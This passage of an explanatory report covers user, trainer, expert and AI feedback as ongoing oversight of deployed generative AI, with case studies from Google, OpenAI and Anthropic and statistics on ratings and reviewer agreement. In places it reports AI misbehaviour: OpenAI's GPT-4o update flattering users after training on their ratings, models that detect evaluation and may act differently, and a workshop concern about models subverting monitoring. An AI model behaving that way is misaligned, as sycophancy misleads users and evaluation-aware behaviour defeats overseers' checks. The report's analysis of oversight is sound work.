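# Feedback and correction by users, human trainers, experts and other AI models as continuous oversight of deployed generative AI

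## What feedback and correction loops are, and when they count as oversight

A generative AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text, images or code in response to a request. A feedback and correction loop is the repeated cycle of observing a deployed model's outputs, judging them, changing the system and checking the change. Developers run these loops to improve their products. Regulators and researchers also see them as a form of oversight, because nobody can test in advance everything that users will ask.

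Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the normal range of a liver blood test and gets a single pair of numbers. She knows the range varies with age and sex, so she presses the thumbs-down button and types a short explanation. A physician who reviews complaints for the developer reads the exchange and confirms the error. An engineer changes the system so that it states what the range depends on, and a colleague then asks the same question in twenty different wordings to check whether the error is gone.

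Google went through a rougher version of this in January 2026. The Guardian had found that AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates above its results, gave liver-test ranges without allowing for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Readers could wrongly conclude that their own results were healthy, Storyboard18 reported. Google removed the summaries for specific queries, but slightly reworded versions, such as "lft reference range", could still bring them up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Storyboard18 added that further checks, some hours after the Guardian published, found no summary for any of the variants tried. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that the removals covered only flagged phrases, not health searches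 as a whole. Journalists therefore found the problem and did much of the visible checking of the fix, which blocked summaries for certain searches but did not change what the model would write about liver tests elsewhere.

Both cases have the same five steps. The first is to observe, which means collecting outputs and people's reactions to them from production traffic (the real requests and responses of a deployed system). The second is to judge whether an output was bad, and how bad. The third is to decide whether the fault deserves action, and how soon. The fourth is to correct the fault by changing the system. The fifth is to check whether the change removed the fault and whether it caused a regression, a loss of quality or safety somewhere else.

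The judgements come from four sources. There are many users, and they know what they wanted, but they often don't know whether the answer was true. AI trainers are people paid to write, rate or correct model outputs, usually by following a rubric (a set of written criteria). Domain experts such as the physician can recognise errors that other people miss, but they are scarce and expensive. AI graders are generative models that score or criticise another model's outputs. They can read far more than any human team, but they also make mistakes. Developers also use human judgements before release, to create training data and fine-tune models (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*).

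### What a correction changes

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. A developer that keeps old checkpoints can put one back into service, which engineers call a rollback.

Some corrections don't change the model's weights. Google's block changed the product around the model. A developer can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided one Sunday in April 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

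Changing the weights means more training. OpenAI describes the usual process as starting from a base model that has already trained on a large body of text. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it writes responses to a prompt, the training software rates each response, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to increase.

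OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering among other things whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is one signal and each w is the importance that the developer gives it. Small changes in the w's can reverse what training favours. Take a blunt answer that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering one that scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. At equal weights the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general.) And because the same weights inside the model serve every conversation, an update meant to mend one kind of answer can alter others that nobody was looking at.

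### Telling oversight apart from its ingredients

Monitoring is the measurement of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The report's "post-deployment" period starts once a system is in at least partial working operation. Feedback is narrower than monitoring and means a judgement on an output, while a correction is a change to the system. Each can happen without the others. For example, a company can track its chatbot's response times without anyone judging its answers, or collect complaints without changing the system.

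Feedback and correction count as oversight only when they are connected and people are involved. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to mitigate the risks of using an AI system, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers must be able to get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take.

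Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report before anyone relies on it, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching results across many cases and eventually retraining the system. Feedback loops are mostly systemic. Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person who reviews logs every week can adjust the system or trigger retraining, but that this changes only future behaviour, not decisions already made.

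These accounts imply that a loop counts as oversight if someone can detect a failure, judge it correctly, change the system in time to matter, and verify that the change worked. Most of this overlaps with the conditions that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They require causal power over the system and its effects, and "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it. They also require self-control and fitting intentions, because a reviewer who is too bored to pay attention, or who doesn't want to find problems, can have full access and power and still not reduce risk. Verification should be a separate condition because a correction can look complete when it isn't. For example, anyone who had tried only Google's original queries would have thought the problem was solved.

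A loop corrects a failure only if people detect it, judge it correctly and fix it in time, so weaknesses at each stage multiply. For example, if a loop detects half of all serious failures, reviewers judge 80% of those correctly, and engineers fix 90% of the correctly judged ones in time, the loop corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, of serious failures. Perfect judging and fixing would raise that only to 50%. Without verification, nobody would know whether the engineers had really fixed 90%.

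If nobody reads the results of a thumbs-down button, the loop fails the first part of the test, because storing a complaint is not the same as detecting a failure. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to give a person influence "pseudo-options". Their examples are malfunctioning stop buttons and settings in which the person's actions are ignored by default, and the unread button is a clear case of the latter. It is arguably worse than no button, because users who press it may believe someone is handling the problem and not report it anywhere else.

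The opposite case is a model that retrains itself automatically. Every night, software turns the day's ratings into a reward signal, updates the weights and deploys the new checkpoint. This system changes quickly and may well improve, but it still fails the test because nobody asks whether the ratings were right or whether the new checkpoint is better than the old one. If users like a certain kind of wrong answer, the pipeline will produce more of it.

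Automatic retraining can still be compatible with oversight. Baum and Laux describe an "anticipatory" form of involvement, in which people set limits before the system operates and revise them after inspecting how it behaves. The same pipeline could count as oversight if engineers restrict what the nightly training may change, examine the results often enough and can restore an earlier checkpoint. Requiring a human signature on each update would not help much. Baum and Laux argue that a person does not become an overseer by clicking "approve" every time without exercising judgement, even though nothing can proceed without the click.

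### Why testing before release is not enough

This effort is necessary because developers can't find all the failures before release. Rao and colleagues give several reasons for this. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good one later. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not.

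In health, users also adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, and their real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, according to Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, think complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. They want developers to look for problems actively and apply what they find to the next version.

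Other failures don't show up in any single output. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, describe a hypothetical writing assistant that serves several teams in an organisation. Each team finds its texts appropriate. Only someone who looks across the teams and over time would notice that the assistant keeps reusing the same narrative structure for unrelated tasks. A reviewer who grades one answer at a time could approve every answer and miss the pattern.

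Rao and colleagues sort the things worth measuring after release into six categories. They developed the categories from a literature review and refined them in three workshops with more than 250 participants in total.

| Category | What monitoring should establish | A concern from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Detecting when a model has become stale |
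| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Speed on given hardware, and downtime |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality | How people and the system work together over time |
| Security | Whether the system is secure against attack and misuse | Whether the model tries to subvert monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws and directives | Whether use stays within the acceptable-use policy |
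| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Which side effects of use anyone can measure |

User feedback falls mainly under human factors, where Rao and colleagues list "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" as a gap. Workshop participants asked, for instance, how teams bring the latest customer feedback into fine-tuning. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which the NIST team reads as a possible sign that research has neglected the area. This evidence, drawn from notes of participants' remarks and from 87 papers released by June 2025, concerns what practitioners feel they lack and does not measure how well feedback loops work.

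Such measurements are rare. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources on machine learning systems of all kinds. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The evidence on generative AI came mostly from outside academic publishing and from vendors' claims. The review also found that software now handles much of the detection and notification, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. The most commonly reported difficulty was tracing a fault to its cause, followed closely by gaps in organisation and skills. The early steps of the loop are therefore better equipped than the later ones. A participant in the NIST workshops raised the resulting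 problem by asking who can act on anything that is found.

### One signal with two uses

Developers use feedback both to measure how well a model is doing and to train it to do better. These two uses interfere with each other, even when the people at every step of the loop are capable.

OpenAI's account of its 2025 update describes both. Before a launch, the company gives a candidate model to a few users and compares it with the current one, partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For this update, it had also introduced a reward signal based on the same kind of ratings. The users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Within days, the company withdrew it for sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In an earlier statement,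 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings had some value because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But if approval rises from 80% to 85% after a developer trains a model to earn approval, the percentage doesn't show whether the answers improved or the model got better at getting people to press the thumbs-up button. Participants in the NIST workshops described this problem as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. A developer could preserve the ratings as a measurement by keeping them out of training, but it would then have to train without its most plentiful evidence of what users want. Developers usually compromise by training on some signals and holding others out as measures. How well this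 works depends on how independent the held-out measures remain of the signals used in training.

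## Detecting problems from what users say and do

Ratings are plentiful only because popular models answer so many requests. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. They sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give such feedback at 1–3%.

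Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user states on purpose, such as a rating or a complaint. To learn about replies that receive none, a developer has to use implicit feedback, which is inferred from what the user does or says next, such as rephrasing a question, deleting an edit or leaving. Implicit feedback is much more common but much harder to interpret.

### Ratings and written complaints

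A rating takes the user one click, and software can count it without anyone reading the conversation. But it records whether the user was pleased, which depends only partly on whether the answer was good. Nam and colleagues point out that users can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand and satisfied by a wrong one that sounds plausible. Users also rate most answers before they can see how the advice turns out. Training on their approval can encourage flattery, as with OpenAI's withdrawn update.

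The people who rate are also unrepresentative. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate put the share at 83%. It doesn't take very strange behaviour to produce such a gap. Suppose that 83% of answers are good, and that dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The positive share of the ratings is then

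0.83 / (0.83 + 0.17k),

which falls to 34% when k is about 9.5.

A standard remedy is post-stratification, which divides conversations into groups, measures each group separately and weights the results by each group's share of traffic. Suppose coding questions are 10% of traffic but receive half the ratings, and that 40% of ratings are positive for coding questions and 90% for all others. The plain average is 65% positive, but the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 85%.

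This corrects for topics that attract more ratings, but not for unhappy users who rate more often within a topic. Thirty thumbs-downs in 1,000 conversations could mean 30 bad answers if every dissatisfied user pressed the button, or 300 if one in ten did, and the counts alone can't show which. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco simulated biased ratings on a public dataset and found that the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical models still missed by 22 to 33 points. When the researchers added rough assumptions about how often users give a thumbs-up and how much thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

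An average rating means little by itself, but a change in the average is more informative, as long as the same kinds of people keep rating in the same way.

A written complaint takes the user minutes to write, and somebody has to read it. It can describe a fault that nobody had thought to measure, but many complaints are too general to do so. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the company's coding agent reported writing over 300,000 lines of code with it in August but being unable, more than a month later, to isolate one persistent bug. The user wanted OpenAI to go back to the late-August version. An engineer can tell from the post that the user is unhappy, but not whether the model had changed, the software around it had changed, or the project had grown so large that any tool would struggle with it.

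### What the next message reveals

Users complain to the model itself far more often than they write to its developer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these reactions into five categories. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

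| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out the error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
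| Positive feedback | Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Users write these messages to get a better answer, so they take no extra effort. That is also why complaints outnumber thanks, which wouldn't improve the answer. The developer, however, has to store the conversations and have people or software read them.

Each category can mislead in its own way. A user may rephrase because the first request was vague, or ask for clarification out of curiosity. A correction may really be a new wish. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would. (They also found that AI graders often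 fail to prefer the answer that a user's correction has improved.) The remaining feedback is useful for personalising answers, but a developer that treats it as evidence of error will try to correct answers that weren't wrong.

Even praise from users can indicate a problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering improper requests that it might have refused.

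Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely, even for a single dataset. WildChat contains over a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in exchange for free access. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found feedback in about 4% of them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model classified every user message and labelled 26.5% as repeated requests with some feedback, 4.8% as repeated requests without any, and 1.25% as praise. The rest were first or new requests. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. The estimates differ partly because some count conversations and others count messages. Much of the remaining difference probably depends on whether a follow-up such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"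 is classified as a complaint about the plot or as the next request. A developer can use any of these definitions to follow a trend, as long as it uses the same one throughout, but none gives the true rate of bad answers.

Automatic extraction adds its own errors. The software that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built in 2024 flagged 134 passages in their hand-labelled conversations, but only 58 were correct. It missed 43 of the 101 real cases and never used the category for pointing out an error without correcting it. On the harder task of labelling every message in a conversation, Liu and colleagues' version found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. Both teams used models from 2023 and 2024. Today's models would presumably do better, but only up to a point, because people disagree about these labels too.

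A cruder method is to measure tone. Nam and colleagues had a model score each developer's message from extremely negative to extremely positive, on the theory that frustration in a message reflects the quality of the reply before it. About 7% of messages were negative and 1% positive, together more than 13 times the number of button presses. The scores matched human labels in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. Early on, the model misclassified pasted error logs as anger. Tone also depends on the user's personality and how stressful the day has been, so the researchers recommend using it to find conversations worth reading, not to measure quality.

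### Edits and departures

When a model writes code or prose into a document, the developer can record whether the user keeps it. This takes no extra effort from the user, but the product has to track the text afterwards, which means monitoring people's own work. The share of suggestions that users accept has proved useful for autocompletion, according to Nam and colleagues, but it is poorly suited to conversation because there is often nothing to accept.

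Keeping an edit is also weak evidence that it was good. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of conversational AI, and one described accepting a poor reply and fixing it by hand because that was faster than asking again. Another admitted to copying and pasting without thinking when short of time. A deletion can be equally misleading if the user has changed plans.

Abandonment is the easiest signal to collect, since every product already logs when people come and go, but users leave both when they get a perfect answer and when they give up. Conversation length doesn't reliably separate the two either. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Whether people return in later weeks is less ambiguous, but it takes weeks to observe and doesn't explain why they returned or left. The correlation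 between a developer's average sentiment in one four-week period and whether they returned in the next was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

### Who stays silent

A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people are likely to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users will respond. Rao and colleagues cite research arguing that people may not report problems if reporting is too burdensome or if they don't know they can. These are judgements, not measurements, but the interviews by Sharma and colleagues make them plausible.

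Most of the experienced users in those interviews first repeated or reworded the request, which one attributed to "sheer laziness". If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One stops giving feedback once the model "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Others could see that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. All five inexperienced participants, who included school teachers and retired people, tended to give up, and several had not known they could give feedback. Sixteen participants are too few to show how common each reason is, but the interviews suggest that developers get the least feedback from the users with the poorest understanding of the product.

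Whether users give feedback depends partly on the design of the feedback process. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked trial participants to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They received 96 submissions for 111 conversations, and every participant's ratio of submissions to conversations was at least two-thirds. A few recruited specialists who have agreed to a procedure are very different from the public, but a small panel like this could give a developer a much less skewed measurement than a feedback button that almost nobody presses.

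Other users stay silent because they haven't noticed anything wrong. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a small app, with those in which it didn't. The sample was almost 10,000 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. Users gave more instructions when there was an artifact, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Some of them may have tested the app or checked the document elsewhere, but if they didn't, users give the least feedback on the output that looks most finished.

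### What privacy rules hide

A thumbs-down is of little use for diagnosis unless someone can read the conversation behind it. Even within one company, the rules for collecting and keeping conversations differ by feedback channel. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code, its programming tool, a short survey during a session records only the rating. A separate question then asks for permission to upload the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months if the user agrees. Users who type the /feedback command send the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. In the Claude apps, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*.

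The developer sees almost nothing from some groups of users. Organisations with a "zero data retention" agreement never see the request for a transcript, and /feedback reports are off by default for customers who reach Claude Code through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers are often businesses with sensitive work, so the feedback underrepresents that kind of use.

Distrust also keeps some users from giving feedback. The blog post *Don't even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* advises readers to avoid the survey because dismissing it might share their conversation with Anthropic. Anthropic states that a dismissal records only the rating, but users who believe the post will not respond. Developers also can't easily study the people who don't respond. The genomics researchers chose not to read their participants' conversations, so they couldn't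 tell whether participants had failed to report on the conversations without feedback or whether those conversations were unrelated to the trial.

### Anthropic's two accounts of degraded quality

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of faults that users noticed before the company understood them. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its models. On 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. A misconfiguration made the model occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change exposed a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

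Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Some users always complain, and at first only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers. Then, on 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Complaints spiked, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the routine change. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had persistently bad results while others saw nothing unusual.

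Anthropic's tests missed these problems, even though the company runs benchmarks, has engineers make spot checks and tries changes on small groups first. Its evaluations were too noisy, and the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the scores didn't reflect what users were seeing. Privacy controls also kept engineers from examining problematic conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

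Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to products built around the models. In February, users complained that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, having decided from its tests that much shorter waits were worth slightly worse results. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and the company eventually reversed the change.

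The second change introduced an ordinary bug. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming them cheaper. The deletion should have happened once, but it recurred on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

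The third change, on 16 April, added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but one test in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (Anthropic's own platforms fully covered by 16 September) | 30 (42) |
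| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most probable word discarded | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on message length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In 2026, Anthropic began investigating in early March, much sooner after the first fault than it had the year before. It still found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, because each change affected different users at different times and their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because people used /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

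This is good evidence that users detect faults that tests miss, and that developers can take weeks to act on users' reports. It doesn't show how often users are right, because companies seldom publish postmortems about complaints that turned out not to involve a fault.

### How many ratings it takes to notice a fault

The delays are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a developer compares the share of rated responses that draw a complaint in two periods. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and an 80% chance of noticing a real change (80% power). If the complaint rate goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of rated responses it needs in each period is approximately

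n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two requirements. To detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, the developer needs about 42,600 rated responses per period.

If a fault doubles complaints in only 5% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.0% to 1.05%, and detecting that takes about 636,000 rated responses per period. Within the affected slice, the rate rises from 1% to 2%, and about 2,300 rated responses are enough to detect it. Getting 2,300 from that slice requires about 46,000 across all traffic, nearly 14 times fewer than 636,000. If users rate 0.6% of responses, as at Google, a developer who checks that slice separately can notice the fault after about 8 million responses per period instead of 106 million.

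The same formula suggests why Anthropic's first fault was so hard to detect. The company hasn't published its complaint rates, but suppose misrouting doubled the rate from 1% to 2% among affected requests. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, detecting the change in the overall rate would have taken some 24 million ratings per period. When 16% were misrouted, about 65,000 would have been enough.

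Developers should therefore record the product, the version and the user's settings with every rating, and compare only ratings for which these match. Dividing ratings by server type, reasoning level and whether a session had gone idle would have helped to reveal Anthropic's faults. However, a developer that checks 100 slices at 5% significance can expect about five false alarms each time. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 deals with this but raises the number of ratings needed per slice from 2,300 to about 5,500, which is still worthwhile.

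*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo's (2025) report for the Codex team, describes how OpenAI took this approach after weeks of public complaints about its coding agent. The main product metrics had not revealed a problem. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace each report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. It also looked for links between hourly user retention and factors such as software version, operating system and hardware. It found several small faults rather than one large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

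OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, a user of the tool, a regression that shipped on 1 October 2025 was still present when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. It produced no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds on computers with certain environment settings. Tibo's list of properties did not include those settings. Fitch reported the cause and a way to reproduce the fault on 8 January 2026.

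## Having AI trainers and domain experts review real outputs

Developers can avoid much of the bias in user feedback by paying people to review a random sample of production traffic. A satisfied user's conversation is as likely to be sampled as an angry user's, so the share of bad answers in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all the traffic that privacy rules let reviewers read. This only works if the reviewers judge the answers correctly, which is harder than drawing the sample.

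### Choosing what to review

A random sample can be small if the fault is common. If 10% of answers are bad, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of the true rate, whether the product answers a hundred thousand questions a day or a billion. But those 400 might include only two answers about tax or five in Swahili. A developer that wants to measure such groups can use a stratified sample, which takes a set number of outputs from each group, and then weight each group's results by its share of all outputs, as in post-stratification.

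Reviewers can also read outputs that users complained about or that software flagged. They find more faults per hour this way, but they can't tell how common the faults are overall. Suppose that software flags 1% of responses, and that 40% of the flagged responses and 2% of the others are bad. A team that reads only flagged responses sees a 40% failure rate when the true rate is 2.4%, and it never sees the 83% of bad responses that the software didn't flag.

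*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that hospitals flag outputs for review based on how models and cases tend to go wrong. The triggers include unsupported citations, agreement with an unsafe premise, answers that change when the model runs again, and rare or urgent cases. The paper prefers this to reviewing a fixed share of cases, but it also recommends that hospitals keep measuring errors on samples from practice. Some of those samples need to be chosen without using the triggers, so that hospitals can find the failures the triggers miss.

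### Agreeing on what counts as bad

The reviewers then need a rubric. If it is just "Is this answer good?", each reviewer has to invent a standard. With a better rubric for the nurse's question about a liver test, reviewers would check whether the answer mentions that the range depends on age and sex, and whether any number in it is wrong.

The review criteria can affect a measured failure rate as much as the model does, so a rate published without its rubric means almost nothing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changing the criteria lowered the measured rate of invented content in the same 100 clinical notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. In a companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that reviewers confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.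 The reviewers in both cases were AI models, but there is little reason to think human reviewers are unaffected by such changes.

Two people should judge each output, or at least a good part of the sample, without seeing each other's verdicts. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which they match, but this can look impressive by accident. If each reviewer calls 10% of answers bad, they would match 82% of the time even if they marked answers at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

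κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Low agreement often means that the rubric is vague. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how serious missing facts were, agreement (kappa) was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one. The pair of models and the set of facts also changed, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Two clinicians later applied the same rubric to different sets of findings. Their grades matched the study's in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

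When reviewers disagree, a third person can decide, but the reason for the disagreement is often more useful than the decision. If one reviewer misread the answer, the developer only has to correct the label. If both readings of the rubric were reasonable, someone should rewrite it, add the case as a worked example, and rejudge earlier cases that the new wording affects. Otherwise the failure rate may change only because the definition of failure did. Sometimes qualified people disagree about what the model should have done, and the record should then keep both verdicts rather than hide the disagreement behind a majority vote.

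Developers also should not assume that human reviewers are right whenever they disagree with the model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the reviewers.

Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which a clinician is wrong in 9.5% and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If both are actually wrong in 1.5%, the second opinion catches fewer errors than its accuracy suggests. The same applies to two human reviewers with the same training. A developer can test for this by mixing in outputs with known faults and measuring the reviewers' sensitivity, which is the share of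 bad outputs they flag. Adding known good outputs also lets the developer measure their specificity, which is the share of good outputs they pass.

### When a generalist is enough

A generalist reviewer is enough if they can check everything in the rubric with the time and materials provided. For example, an AI trainer can usually tell whether an answer followed the instructions, kept to the requested length or matched an attached document. But checking whether a drug dose is safe for someone with kidney disease takes a clinician or pharmacist.

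Experts are especially useful for noticing what is missing. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared AI-drafted replies to patients that clinicians had used with those they had not. The used drafts had 60% fewer errors, so the clinicians' selection did screen out errors. But a larger share of the remaining errors were failures to escalate care, to say when the patient should seek help, or to consider other diagnoses, and a draft can have these faults even if every sentence in it is accurate.

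Reviewers need some local knowledge. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and a specialist from another country might have approved them unchanged, but much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practices and patients' expectations.

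Since experts are expensive, a developer can have generalists review everything and pass on what they find doubtful. But generalists may not doubt a wrong answer that is persuasive. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the answers that generalists approved. Someone also has to act on the experts' reports, which OpenAI failed to do before releasing its sycophantic update in April 2025.

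### How OpenAI used clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, describes a much more thorough use of experts. It covers three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis, mania or other severe symptoms, those about suicide and self-harm, and those in which the user seems emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

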